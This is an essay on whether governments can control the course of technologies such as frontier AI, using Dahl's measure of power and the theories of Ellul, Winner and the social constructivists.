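# Political control of advanced technology and the companies that build it

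## What political control of a technology means

Political control of a technology is the ability of public authorities to change the technology's course in the direction they choose. Governments routinely attempt this by licensing medicines, inspecting nuclear reactors and banning the sale of certain computer chips to certain countries. Sociologists and political theorists have long disputed whether such efforts change where a technology ends up or only alter minor details of a process that runs by itself. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul held that technical development had escaped political control. Artificial intelligence has revived the dispute because a small number of private companies build the most capable systems and improve them faster than legislatures usually pass laws.

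### A difference from what would have happened

The words "would otherwise have been" are the most difficult part of the definition. The political scientist Robert Dahl explained why they matter in *The Concept of Power* (1957), using two traffic examples. In the first, a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do. Nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. In the second, a policeman at a junction orders drivers who would normally have gone straight to turn left, and they do. He has power over them because his order changed what they did.

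Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Let p1 be the probability that someone acts in a given way when the would-be power holder intervenes, and p2 the probability of the same act without the intervention. The amount of power is then

M = p1 − p2

Robert Dahl's "The Concept of Power" defines the amount of power, M, as the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome. In one example, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he does not, so M is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, M is zero, regardless of the quality of the speech.

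A government might require AI companies to run safety tests that all of them already run. Every company would comply, but the rule would change almost nothing at first. It might matter later if a company would otherwise have dropped the tests. Conversely, a government might hope for slower progress and get it because electricity runs short. *Power and luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) examines the suggestion that getting what one wants without trying is luck and should not count as power. Whether or not it counts as power, it is not control under the definition above.

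M, Dahl's measure of power, can also be negative, as when a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably sends the boy off swimming. A research ban that drove scientists abroad, where they worked faster, would also make M negative. Dahl's measure doesn't specify what the power holder intends, so a definition of control must add that the change goes the way the authorities chose.

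Nobody ever observes both probabilities for the same event. For example, regulators were part of the history of nuclear power, so nobody can observe how it would have developed without them.

### Four powers, and the car

Political "control" of a technology can mean at least four different powers. A state may be able to stop a technology, so that nobody builds it or its owners give it up. It may be able to slow development, which gives people more time but doesn't change what is eventually built. It may be able to steer development by changing which designs engineers pursue and which safeguards they build in. And it may be able to decide who uses the technology.

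The government of a small country that imports all its cars can control quite effectively who drives, by setting a minimum age, testing learners and taking licences away from drunk drivers. It can also slow the spread of cars with a heavy purchase tax. But it has almost no say in how cars develop, because foreign manufacturers design for large markets and will not rework an engine for a tiny one. At best, it can choose among models shaped by other countries' rules and tastes. It could legally ban cars from its own roads immediately, but the rest of the world would go on building them, and the members of parliament who voted for the ban would soon have to answer to voters who drive to work.

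The question "does this state control the car?" has no useful answer until someone says which power they mean and over what territory. Nor can these powers be added up. Dahl compared his own near-certain ability to bring ten students to a Friday examination with the ability of the New Haven police to stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought that any judgement about which of them had more power would be arbitrary, because no common scale combines the kind of behaviour, the number of people and the size of the change. The same problem arises with a state that regulates use tightly but has no influence on design, because no common scale combines control over use with control over design.

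### The same powers over AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models count changes from month to month. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers. Training or running a model takes compute, which is computing work done on large numbers of specialised chips and measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Governments are interested in compute partly because they can count it, so a law can impose a duty that begins at a fixed number of operations. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

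Publishing a model's weights most affects the power to decide who uses it. While the weights stay on a company's servers, a government can order the company to cut off a customer or a whole country. Once they are published, no single company can cut off access. Clark (2026) writes in *Into the mist* that when open-weight models become good enough to run autonomous software agents, control of those agents through companies' own platforms falls to zero, and the agents spread as far as the available compute allows. States could still restrict chips and punish misuse, as they punish people who drive without a licence, but both take far more work than sending an order to one company.

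### Authority, capacity and will

A government may fail to control a technology because it lacks legal authority, state capacity or political will, and the remedy depends on which is missing. Legal authority is the right to make a decision. State capacity is the staff, knowledge, money and legal powers (such as the power to demand records or impose fines) needed to carry out that decision. Political will is the willingness of the people in office to use their authority and capacity.

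Authority over a technology is often split between branches and levels of government. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), an interview study of AI governance in one US state, describes how the executive can order inventories of AI systems and create oversight teams alone, but needs the legislature to establish public enforcement or give citizens a right to sue. States also make their own laws. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A president generally cannot override such state laws without an act of Congress, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes in its comparison with the United States, and an executive order of December 2025 did not change that.

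Governments often have authority that they lack the capacity to use. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) points out that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to exercise them. Dahl's parking police are an everyday example, since they had all the authority they needed but only about half the effect. One participant in *Between Niti and Nyaya* said that the people implementing the state's commitments were overwhelmed, and that the pace of some commitments depended on what those people could manage.

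That explanation deserves some suspicion, since it is more comfortable to tell an interviewer "we lacked the staff" than "we did not want to". The study also allows for another reading, in which state AI governance is largely symbolic, reassuring the public but changing little. Limited capacity, industry influence and the wish for economic growth can also work together. A government that does not want enforcement can leave the regulator short of money, which looks from outside like a lack of capacity.

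A government's will to control a technology is easiest to see when it changes and little else does. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced AI models. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), an essay on the different powers that states and companies hold, recounts that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips. The United States could still run export controls, but its new government wanted different ones.

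A state's capacity for control also depends on whom it is trying to control. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished despotic power, the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with groups in society, from infrastructural power, the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the state's territory. Capitalist democracies have little despotic power and a great deal of infrastructural power. They can tax wages at source, for example, which states before about 1850 could not do. Yet Mann judged them feeble towards dominant groups, at least compared with most historical states. He called his generalisations about industrial societies tentative, and he wrote long before frontier AI models existed. Still, his work gives reason to think that a state's ability to tax every wage earner is poor evidence that it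 can overrule its largest companies.

### Control by an executive and democratic control

Suppose a president secretly orders a company to withdraw a model without giving a reason, and the company obeys. This is political control, because a public authority has changed the technology's course in the direction it chose, but few people would call it democratic. Democratic control also requires reasons the public can examine, legal limits a court can enforce, and officials voters can remove.

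Tran therefore treats capacity and legitimacy as separate questions to examine together. Some definitions build part of legitimacy into capacity. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome, and requires that these people answer for failing to do so. This is a useful standard for a well-run institution, but it is too narrow for asking whether states can control technology at all, because unaccountable governments have also changed the course of technologies.

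By mid-2026 the US government had arranged for official reviews of frontier models before release, but according to Chesterman the arrangement was voluntary and the benchmarking process was classified. Voters can hardly judge a review when they aren't allowed to see its method. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further and proposes that the government should have the power to block a model's release. The power would be limited to four named risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

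Such limits slow the state down, which matters if models improve within months, but they may not make it weaker overall. In Mann's comparison of the Second World War, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which had high despotic power, mobilised their societies less fully than Britain, whose government had to keep its citizens' support. He thought the two dictatorships had probably traded away some ability to get things done.

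### Three versions of the sceptical thesis

People who say that politics cannot control technology make claims of very different strength. The strongest, the inevitability thesis, is that no political decision can change a technology's course. A more moderate claim, the veto thesis, is that states can block particular items but cannot set the direction. The mildest, the weakness thesis, is that states could control the technology but currently lack the means or the will.

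Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, give a recent statement of the inevitability thesis in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream whose water reaches the valley floor even if barriers delay it. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. These cases are good evidence that if one inventor doesn't develop a technology, another will, but much weaker evidence that this happens when governments deliberately block it, because no government was trying to stop Hall or Héroult.

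Barnett and colleagues also concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, so their remaining claim is that states cannot stop a technology or change the long-run direction of development. They limit this claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. They exclude nuclear energy because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning, for now, because its benefits would take many decades to arrive. Both exclusions are reasonable. Given these limits, a single case would refute the thesis if states had kept a feasible technology out of use for decades despite its large, early benefits and the lack of a good substitute. The thesis also needs a time limit, since no amount of waiting can disprove "it will come eventually". In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago argues that societies can deliberately develop some technologies before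 others. If he is right, societies can influence the order in which technologies arrive even where they cannot choose which ones eventually do.

The veto thesis would fail if a government chose a technical direction that companies were not already taking, those companies adopted it and kept to it, and comparable companies outside the policy's reach did not adopt it. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, a 1964 article, discusses the idea that the essence of power is the ability to restrict the range of outcomes. On that view, however, a veto is already control, and a state that blocks enough of the alternatives has in effect chosen the one that remains. The thesis therefore depends on companies having many ways around each ban.

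Some people in the industry believe the reverse of the veto thesis. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He meant that AI progress is unstoppable, but people can choose the order of inventions, the applications and the manner of release. He and the founders of Mechanize run companies that profit from building the technology they call unstoppable. They may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to want independent evidence.

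In his later essay on policy, Amodei comes close to the weakness thesis. He argues that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. He also says it was hard earlier to convince most policymakers that anything beyond a hands-off approach made sense, and hard to design good rules even where the will existed. It would count against the thesis if a government, with its present laws and staff, made a frontier developer reverse an important decision against the company's own interest, in time to matter. It would also count against the thesis if a state with clear authority, ample staff and firm will tried and got nowhere, since lack of means or will would not explain that failure. The bolder versions would then look better.

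### What kinds of evidence exist

Historical cases are the most direct test of the inevitability thesis, because one clear case of a technology being stopped is enough to refute it. But they cannot show what would have happened without state intervention. A technology that a state banned may have been about to fail because of its cost. Historians may also miss technologies that a state suppressed very early, because these may have left no record. Statistical studies that compare voters' preferences with later policy cover hundreds of decisions, which guards against picking only favorable examples. But it is hard to tell from these studies whether politicians followed the public or both followed someone else.

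Measurements of what happened after a rule took effect come closest to Dahl's subtraction, at least where researchers can compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. But each measurement covers one rule and one outcome over a few years. A rule may reduce a pollutant or a data practice, yet its effect tells us little about where the technology will go in thirty years. Studies of export controls, which require a licence before chips or software go abroad, deal with goods that can be counted. But smugglers and governments both hide what they do, and a control that restricts supply this year may push the target country to build its own. Open confrontations between governments and AI companies show who gave way, but they are few and recent, and they leave out every company that complied quietly before a dispute began.

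An official announcement shows that a body has a mandate, as Tran observes, but only an evaluation of the body's work can show that it does the work. Where there is no evidence, the body's capacity is unresolved rather than absent. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a stricter standard to the power to stop an AI system, which they regard as a claim rather than a fact if nobody has ever used or tested it. That is mostly right, but another of Dahl's examples shows an exception. A professor threatens to fail a student who does not read a certain book over the holidays, and the chance that the student reads it rises from about 1 in 100 to 99 in 100, without the professor having to fail anyone. An unused power can therefore be real, but the evidence for it has to be a change in what the other side does.

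## Ellul and Winner on technology that escapes politics

The inevitability thesis had an able defender long before large AI models existed. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, Ellul (1964) calls it vanity to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world. Ellul, a professor of history and sociology at Bordeaux, knew politics firsthand, as he had been a leader in the French Resistance and later took part in his city's politics. He argues from a definition of method to the conclusion that voters cannot control a technical economy, but some steps in his argument are much weaker than others.

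### From method to necessity

Ellul used the word *technique* for much more than machines, which confused his first English readers. In *Technique and Control*, Elwell (2026) explains it as the whole range of standardised procedures for reaching goals, including machines, bureaucracies, training courses, advertising and the habit of looking for the most efficient means to any goal. An assembly line is a technique, and so is a political party's system for choosing which doors to knock on. Elwell places Ellul in the line of Max Weber, the German sociologist who thought that calculation about goals was replacing tradition, moral values and emotion as reasons for acting.

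For Ellul, an activity becomes technique when somebody deliberately compares methods to find the one best way of doing it. Village bakers have always had ways of making bread, but an engineer who measures loaves per hour to find the best one turns baking into technique. This much is observation, and the history of business supports it. But the definition is so wide that it also includes tax collection, courts and safety inspections, which governments use to control technology, and this causes a problem later in the argument.

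Ellul then claims that the most efficient method pushes out choice. Nobody can choose whether 4 is greater than 3, he says, and once experts have measured two methods, picking the worse one is a mistake. A hospital doesn't vote on which of two operations to use when it knows which one saves more patients. Over time, people also stop asking what the methods are for. Ellul thought that the aims of technology had been clear a century and a half earlier and that people had since lost sight of them. He cites the scientists at Los Alamos, who lived in isolation in the desert because their experiments were dangerous, and who had given up the comforts that people expected from technical progress. When technicians notice that the purpose is missing, they offer to calculate one by measuring human needs, which leaves out whatever they cannot measure.

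Ellul's argument depends on the assumption that a single measure will win everywhere. One method can rank above another, as 4 ranks above 3, only after someone has decided what to measure. A bread factory beats the village baker on loaves per hour, may lose on taste, and falls somewhere in between if the village also cares about jobs. Outside pressure does sometimes select one measure, as war selects for firepower and a price war selects for cost. But then the pressure explains the result, and a government may be able to change the pressure.

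One technique also creates a need for others. Factories drew workers into cities, crowded cities needed sewers and timetables, and all of these needed trained staff and therefore schools. Ellul complains that technicians always answer a technical problem with a technical solution. He mentions the "thinking machines" of his day, which engineers offered as a way to help people cope with their other machines. *Ellul and Technique*, a summary of his theory, lists self-augmentation and a tendency to accelerate among the features of technical progress, and adds that technique cannot yet control its own errors. Presumably people still correct those errors, which fits poorly with the claim that technique runs without human guidance.

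We can observe that techniques need one another, but it is an assumption that people will always supply what a technique needs and never give up the technique instead.

### How the state becomes technical

According to Ellul, private individuals first built many of the services that states now run, including schools and welfare. *Technique and Control* lists why he thought the state took them over. Once the methods worked, people wanted them nationwide. Research and upkeep became too expensive for individuals and often for companies. New methods caused pollution and health problems that private firms could not or would not deal with. Above all, the industrial economy had become so tightly connected that only the state could coordinate it. Ellul saw in the United States "an enormous technical organism" that handled insurance, drug testing, vaccination, research subsidies and propaganda.

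A state that runs technical systems has to run them well, so it hires technicians. Politicians still set the goals, which in practice are economic and military power, but the technicians choose the means. Ellul expects governments to arrive at similar solutions because they face the same problems. For example, a rich, stable country with open borders would attract more people than it could take in, and a dictatorship with open borders would lose its population. Both therefore end up with border police, permits and planning offices, whatever their form of government.

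Few people would dispute that the technical state has grown, but the prediction of convergence has failed in at least one important case. Ellul thought it unthinkable that a state would neither own broadcasting nor strongly oversee it, because private owners could agitate against the state. Elwell points out that private media empires proved possible in the United States after it dropped the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to present contrasting views on public issues. The American and Chinese governments have had the same transmitters but have made opposite choices about who may own them.

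Ellul concludes from the technical state that the public cannot control a technical economy. Elected representatives formally outrank every official, but a representative who intervenes for constituents, perhaps to save a railway line that the planners want to close, only disturbs the plan. To propose a better plan, the representative would need the planners' knowledge, and would then be thinking as they do. Meanwhile, the technicians become an elite close to power, and competing parties use propaganda that wears down voters' ability to judge. Elections, courts and constitutions remain, but as a familiar facade. Ellul later devoted a book, *The Political Illusion*, to the voters' side of this argument.

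Most voters cannot check an economic plan, but they may still be able to control it, just as patients who cannot judge a surgeon's stitching can still refuse the operation. Ellul's conclusion holds only if the experts' choice of means leaves no real choice of ends, so it depends on the same doubtful assumption about a single measure of efficiency.

Ellul gave democracies some credit for slowing the adoption of new techniques, because a democratic government has to justify each one to its citizens and justify it again before extending it. But he thought the government always gives in eventually. Elwell's example is the Patriot Act, the American surveillance and policing law that Congress passed within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of its provisions are still in force. Yet in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the government had justified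 under that law. A defender of Ellul can answer that an official oversight board had found the programme to be of little use, so the state was only dropping an inefficient technique. A clearer test of his claim would be whether a state ever gives up a technique that works well.

### Winner's version without the monster

One early objection was that Ellul treated a set of methods as a living creature. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) describes a conference that discussed an essay by Ellul on the same theme. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the essay but said that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". The American political theorist Langdon Winner tried to keep Ellul's observations without treating technology as a living thing.

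Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, bases his account on what he calls the technological imperative, the idea that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. He insists that there is nothing mysterious about this, since the things a device needs in order to run can be listed. A car, for example, needs factories, mechanics, fuel and roads. An innovation can even create a new scarcity, as when hearts became scarce after surgeons learned to transplant them.

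The lists grow because every item on them has its own requirements. Winner quotes the economic historian David Landes on how this happened in the industrial revolution. Textile machines needed energy, which came from coal and steam engines. The engines and machines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Steam made factory cities possible, and their mills and water pipes used still more iron. Moving all these goods required railways and steamships, which used more iron and fuel and opened new markets for the factories.

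Winner argues that if people want a result and have chosen a means to it, they must also supply whatever that means requires, and whatever those requirements need in turn. He compares this to having a child, where one decision commits the parents to years of further ones. The commitment can also become a moral standard. When homes and hospitals depend on electricity, a person who opposes the next power station seems malicious or mad. People may also meet the requirements before the technology arrives, as when governments that want to industrialise study industrialised countries and rebuild their own institutions to match.

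On this view, a society need not take up a given technology, but if it does, it acquires obligations it did not choose and may not have foreseen. That is a much better claim than Ellul's, partly because researchers can test it by checking whether the technology runs somewhere else without a supposed requirement. In the 1960s many city planners believed that a city full of cars needed motorways through its centre. Residents of Vancouver stopped the ones planned for their city centre and people there still drive, so part of what looked like a requirement of the car was a decision by planners.

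Winner also describes a slower process he calls drift. Engineers who make computers more powerful are seldom interested in the full range of uses, and those who build a particular application know little about its social effects. By the time anyone studies the effects, they are part of ordinary life. He notes that children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists began to treat its effects on them as a serious question. David Collingridge soon turned this timing problem into a famous dilemma. Winner himself speaks of a "voluntary determinism" in which people go along with the drift, call it progress, and regard any demand to know the outcome in advance as backward.

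### Ends that follow the means

A book excerpt published by Mars Hill Audio defines Winner's term *reverse adaptation* as the process in which people adjust their ends to suit the technical means available. This reverses the usual order, in which people have a goal and look for a means. For example, a school that wants its pupils to reason clearly might buy a system of multiple-choice tests and, after some years, define good reasoning as what the tests can measure. According to Winner, the managers of technical systems in large industries do this on purpose. They secure their markets, influence the politicians who regulate them, look for new missions for equipment they already own, promote the needs they serve and find crises that justify expansion.

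This is the most damaging part of the theory to hopes of political control. Suppose road engineers run a transport ministry, and the ministry seeks and gets more roads. By Dahl's subtraction, the ministry would have a good deal of power, since fewer roads would have been built without it. But the ministry took its goal from the people whose work it was supposed to direct. Counting how often a government gets its way will not reveal this, so someone also has to find out where the government's goals came from.

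Dahl's best-known book, *Who Governs?*, is a study of New Haven. Winner proposes asking "What governs?" instead, in a passage reprinted in The Frailest Thing's blog post *Reframing Technocracy*. He wants to know whether some conditions and requirements determine how an advanced society runs, whoever holds office. For example, an electricity ministry might approve a new plant because the utility forecasts a shortage. The utility bases its forecast on what manufacturers plan to sell, and the manufacturers base their plans on the ministry never letting supply run short. Everybody involved can truthfully say they had no choice. Nobody is secretly directing them, and voting out the minister would change very little.

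Winner's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He invites readers to send him lists of technical changes that people really chose, and promises to agree with them. But he argues that the word "chosen" does not fit important categories of change. In each category, he finds a real process and a willingness to let it continue with little intervention. People can lose that willingness, so he is not arguing that these changes are inevitable.

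The book's last chapter takes up the image of Frankenstein that Ong had used against Ellul. Winner argues that Victor Frankenstein's fault in Mary Shelley's novel lies less in making the creature than in running away from it and refusing responsibility for its life among people.

### The politics of bridges and bombs

Three years later, Winner (1980) sharpened the theory in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, arguing that some technologies require a particular political arrangement, or at least fit one much better than another. His clearest example is the atomic bomb. As long as a country has one, it needs a closed and rigid chain of command, because the alternative is too dangerous. Friedrich Engels had made a similar argument about cotton mills a century earlier, saying that the machines would set the workers' hours no matter who owned the mill.

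The atomic bomb supports the claim, because a state with nuclear weapons needs strict authority over the people who handle them. It less fully supports the fear behind the claim, that the habit of secrecy will spread to the rest of government. As Winner himself recognised, whether it spreads depends on courts, legislatures and newspapers. Most states have no nuclear weapons and so don't need this kind of authority to control them.

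Readers remember the essay for another example, which Winner used to show that a design can settle a political question without any law. Robert Moses, who directed public building in New York for decades, built low overpasses over the parkways on Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance, and buses were twelve feet high. Winner relied on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, in which a colleague said Moses had made the overpasses low deliberately. Poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, would have trouble reaching the beach he had built.

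In 1999 the German sociologist Bernward Joerges objected that the rules already kept buses off these parkways, and that other roads led to the beach. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper added in the same year that timetables showed buses going to the beach. The planning historian Thomas Campanella later measured the overpasses and found them lower than those on comparable parkways nearby, which makes Caro's account of the motive more believable. The effect is still doubtful, because if buses could not use the road anyway, the bridges changed almost nothing while the rule lasted, and Dahl's M was close to zero. Winner's point now holds only for durability, since a new administration could quickly repeal a bus ban, but raising the bridges would take years and a great deal of money.

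Winner's essay also gives an undisputed example. Steps, narrow doors and high kerbs kept disabled people out of public life, mostly because designers had not considered their needs. Disabled Americans organised in the 1970s, and legislation later required ramps, lifts and accessible buses. The design had political effects, as Winner said, but government was still able to change it.

### Who decides what counts as better

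Sociologists who called themselves social constructivists attacked the idea that technical development has a logic of its own. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published a study of the bicycle that became the standard case. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s now looks like a clumsy ancestor of the modern one, but athletic young men of the time thought it excellent because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Many women and older men expected it to throw them on their heads. Pinch and Bijker argue that there were in effect two artefacts, an admirable one and a dangerous one, and that no neutral test could establish which was the real bicycle.

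The air tyre had a similar history. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, and sporting riders, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until cyclists with air tyres began to win races. Riders then saw the tyre as a way to go faster. The low-wheeled safety bicycle took nearly twenty years to settle into its familiar form. If Pinch and Bijker are right, efficiency does not explain why this design won, because engineers called it the most efficient only after various groups of riders had settled what a bicycle was for.

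A defender of Ellul can reply that the tyre won on a stopwatch, so measurement did end the argument. But it could do so only because the riders already cared about racing, which Ellul's account leaves out. A stronger reply is that the bicycle is an easy case. It stands alone and costs little, and a rider who dislikes one design can buy another. Users of a power grid have no such freedom, and Thomas Hughes showed that large systems of this kind gather momentum as they grow.

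Winner had anticipated the constructivist position, which he called the "social determination of technology." He thought it a useful corrective to naive determinism. But he warned that, taken literally, it implies that technical things do not matter at all, since whoever finds the social interests behind a device has explained everything important about it. In a later reply to the constructivists, he complained that they studied how groups shape a device but neglected the groups that never had a say and the device's effects on people.

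A plainer objection is that a technology can depend on human choices at every point without any government being able to control it. Riders, racers and manufacturers shaped the bicycle, for example, and no public authority decided how it would develop.

In *Questioning Technology* (1999), the American philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg argues that efficiency does not determine design by itself. Several designs usually work about equally well, and social interests decide among them. Engineers then write the decision into their standards, where it looks like a technical necessity. For example, children once worked in factories on machines built to a child's height, and owners said that industry could not do without child labor. After the law removed children from the factories, engineers built machines for adults, and nobody now regards the smaller machines as an efficient option that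 society gives up for the sake of children.

His other example is the steamboat boiler. Boiler explosions killed thousands in the United States in the first half of the nineteenth century, though for much of that time engineers knew how to make boilers safer. Safer boilers cost more, so boat owners resisted them. In 1852 Congress passed a strong law that limited boiler pressure, required tests and set up inspections. From then on, a good boiler was one that met the safety rules, and engineers looked for the cheapest way to meet them.

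Ellul's best answer would be that Congress made boilers safer but left the steamboat in place. Safer travel probably attracted more passengers, and the state became more technical by adding a corps of boiler inspectors. He would be right about both, but the safer boilers also saved passengers' lives, and a theory that treats this as a detail leaves out what most people want from political control.

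### Whether anything could count against Ellul

Critics often say that no evidence could refute Ellul's thesis, because it treats an unregulated technology as technique that has escaped politics and treats regulation as more technique. In this form the criticism is fair, and the problem is the definition. If *technique* includes every deliberate and efficient method, then it is true by definition that governments can control technique only by using technique. That doesn't tell us whether regulation can prevent a particular harm, such as boiler explosions.

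Ellul has a partial defence. In the foreword to the American edition, he denied being a fatalist and named events that would prove his forecast wrong, including a general war that destroyed technological society, an intervention by God, and a growing number of people who saw the threat to their freedom and resolved to change the course of development. Historians can look for the last of these. But it contradicts his flat denial, near the end of the book, that anyone can check or guide the technical world, and the foreword's position is the more defensible of the two.

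Elwell sensibly treats Ellul's theory as a set of separate predictions. The one about broadcasting failed. Elwell also doubts Ellul's view that dictatorships exploit technology better than democracies. He argues that subordinates hesitate to bring a dictator bad news, and cites the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Ellul's prediction that propaganda methods would become steadily more powerful looks much better, though it concerns what organisations can do to people rather than whether governments can direct those organisations.

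Belief that technology escapes political control complicates the evidence, because people who hold it may not try to control technology. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. A legislature that accepts the argument made by the founders of Mechanize, for example, will see no reason to pay for inspectors. A historian looking back thirty years later will find a technology that nobody controlled, and may count it as support for Ellul.

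Winner suggested finding out what a technology really requires by taking it apart or switching it off for a time to see what depends on it. He called this epistemological Luddism, after the English textile workers who broke machines. Nordmann, in *Epistemological Luddism*, traces the idea to the political and artistic modernism of the twentieth century. The method is also an experiment, and about as close as anyone can get to observing Dahl's missing probability. If a city closes a road for repairs and part of the traffic disappears instead of moving to other streets, its planners learn that the road was creating some of its own demand. The method works badly for the systems Winner worried about most, which nobody dares to switch off.

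### Which sceptical thesis is left

The inevitability thesis fails as a general claim because efficiency does not determine a single design, Congress changed what boat owners built, and Ellul himself acknowledged that determined people could upset his forecast. The thesis could still hold for particular technologies where competition imposes one measure on everybody, but then competition would explain the inevitability, and Ellul's account of technique would add little.

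Ellul's and Winner's arguments leave the weakness thesis intact, though neither man would have welcomed it. Its supporters would give the state more experts, but Ellul thought the state lost its independence through its experts. Reverse adaptation gives some support to that worry, because a large and well-funded agency can still take its goals from the industry it oversees.

The veto thesis holds in a narrower form, closer to Winner than to Ellul, without the claim that states can only forbid things. The boiler law set requirements for builders, and they met them. This case is not quite decisive without a comparison to similar boats outside the law, but after decades of explosions it is hard to believe that the owners were about to act on their own. The law did not interfere with the growth of steam transport, on which merchants, farmers and whole towns had come to depend. A government can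 change the parts and safeguards of such a technology fairly freely, as long as everything that depends on it keeps working. To change its overall direction, the government would have to find those people another way to live and trade, or act before they came to depend on it.

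## Bureaucracy, media and the illusion of control

A government can act before people come to depend on a technology only if someone in it is free to decide. Ellul (1965) argued in *L'illusion politique* (*The Political Illusion*) that this freedom was disappearing. He called the belief that citizens control the state through politics, and that politics can solve any social problem, the political illusion. He thought this belief had grown along with the state. In his view, as governments took on more of social life and more people took part in politics, it came to seem odd that a university or a charity should want to stay independent.

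Some of Ellul's claims are hard to take seriously, such as his claim that the American state of 1960 had more in common with the Soviet state than with the American state of 1910. The comparison ignores freedoms that Soviet citizens lacked, such as the freedom to start an opposition newspaper. The political scientist Patrick Chastenet, who is otherwise sympathetic to Ellul, makes a similar complaint in The Ellul Forum's *The Politics of Jacques Ellul* (2006). He writes that Ellul demanded so much of democracy that he gave up distinguishing imperfect democracies from totalitarian regimes. Ellul's account of how elected officials lose control of decisions is much better, and researchers can check parts of it.

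### The necessary and the ephemeral

According to Ellul, a real political decision is a choice between several workable options that settles something lasting about the future. Poland had no options in 1940, because a defeated country takes the victor's terms. Ellul thought modern governments were drifting towards the same position in peacetime. In his view, circumstances dictated their lasting decisions, which he called "necessary", while their free decisions, which he called "ephemeral", concerned passing matters.

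Much of the necessity comes from technique, since specialists prepare the options and carry out whatever the minister picks. If they disagree, the minister asks another specialist which option is technically best. Ellul admits that specialists make mistakes, such as France's rush to build dams in 1945, but says that hardly anybody outside the profession can argue with them at the time.

Technical projects also outlast governments. His best example is the uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, in southern France. Work began in 1955 on the advice of technicians, before politicians had taken it up, and successive governments continued it until 1958. In the summer of 1962 the same politicians attacked the plant as militarist. He says that by then no government, whatever its politics, could change what the country had begun.

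Pierrelatte shows that a project can move faster than a parliament. Somebody still chose to approve the work in 1955, and the problem is that so few people had a say. Ellul also claimed that governments of the right had to accept the post-war nationalisations for technical reasons. That seemed true for about twenty years, but in 1987 a government of the right sold Société Générale, a bank that France had nationalised in 1945. Social security, his other example, has lasted, but millions of voters draw benefits from it, which explains its survival at least as well as technique does.

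France was also an unusual place from which to generalise. The Fourth Republic went through some twenty governments between 1946 and 1958, so officials were often the only people who stayed long enough to finish a project. Hanks (2010) observes that Ellul's statements sometimes seem false because he had French politics in mind. Ellul raised the problem himself in a preface for American readers, though he thought France could serve as a warning to other countries.

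Ellul's critics usually reply that politicians choose the ends and experts choose only the means. Ellul answered that nobody really chose the ends either. Every French party wanted fast growth and better public services, and the experts then worked out what was affordable and what had to come first. The sociologist Michel Crozier had a better objection. He argued that experts are powerful only while a field is uncertain, because once they turn their knowledge into rules, other people can apply it without them. Ellul replied that successful experts get permanent jobs instead. As economic forecasting improved, the French state set up a standing body of planners rather than dismissing its forecasters. Ellul was right about that example, though non-experts have taken over plenty of routine work, as Crozier expected.

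Algeria exposes a weakness in Ellul's argument. No technician could say whether France should leave, so by his own account this was a purely political question. Yet he concludes that events dictated every decision there too. If he takes expert advice as proof that experts decide, and the lack of it as proof that events decide, no decision could count as free. Portugal faced similar wars in its African colonies and kept fighting until 1974, twelve years after France left Algeria. Perhaps both empires had to end, but governments seem to have had some choice over when, and that mattered to the people doing the fighting.

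Ellul says that free decisions are becoming rarer, but he denies having said that they are impossible. He supports his claim of a decline with examples rather than a count.

### Politics among images

On this account, governments remain free to deal with the news of the day. Most people know public affairs only through the media, so they and their representatives argue about images of events. Each story replaces the last, and a voter who reacts strongly to every headline has little time to connect them or to remember what a minister promised months earlier. *Radical Upheavals in the Sixties and Since* (Winner, 2016) quotes a line based on this reasoning, that a man who reads his paper every day "is certainly not a free person".

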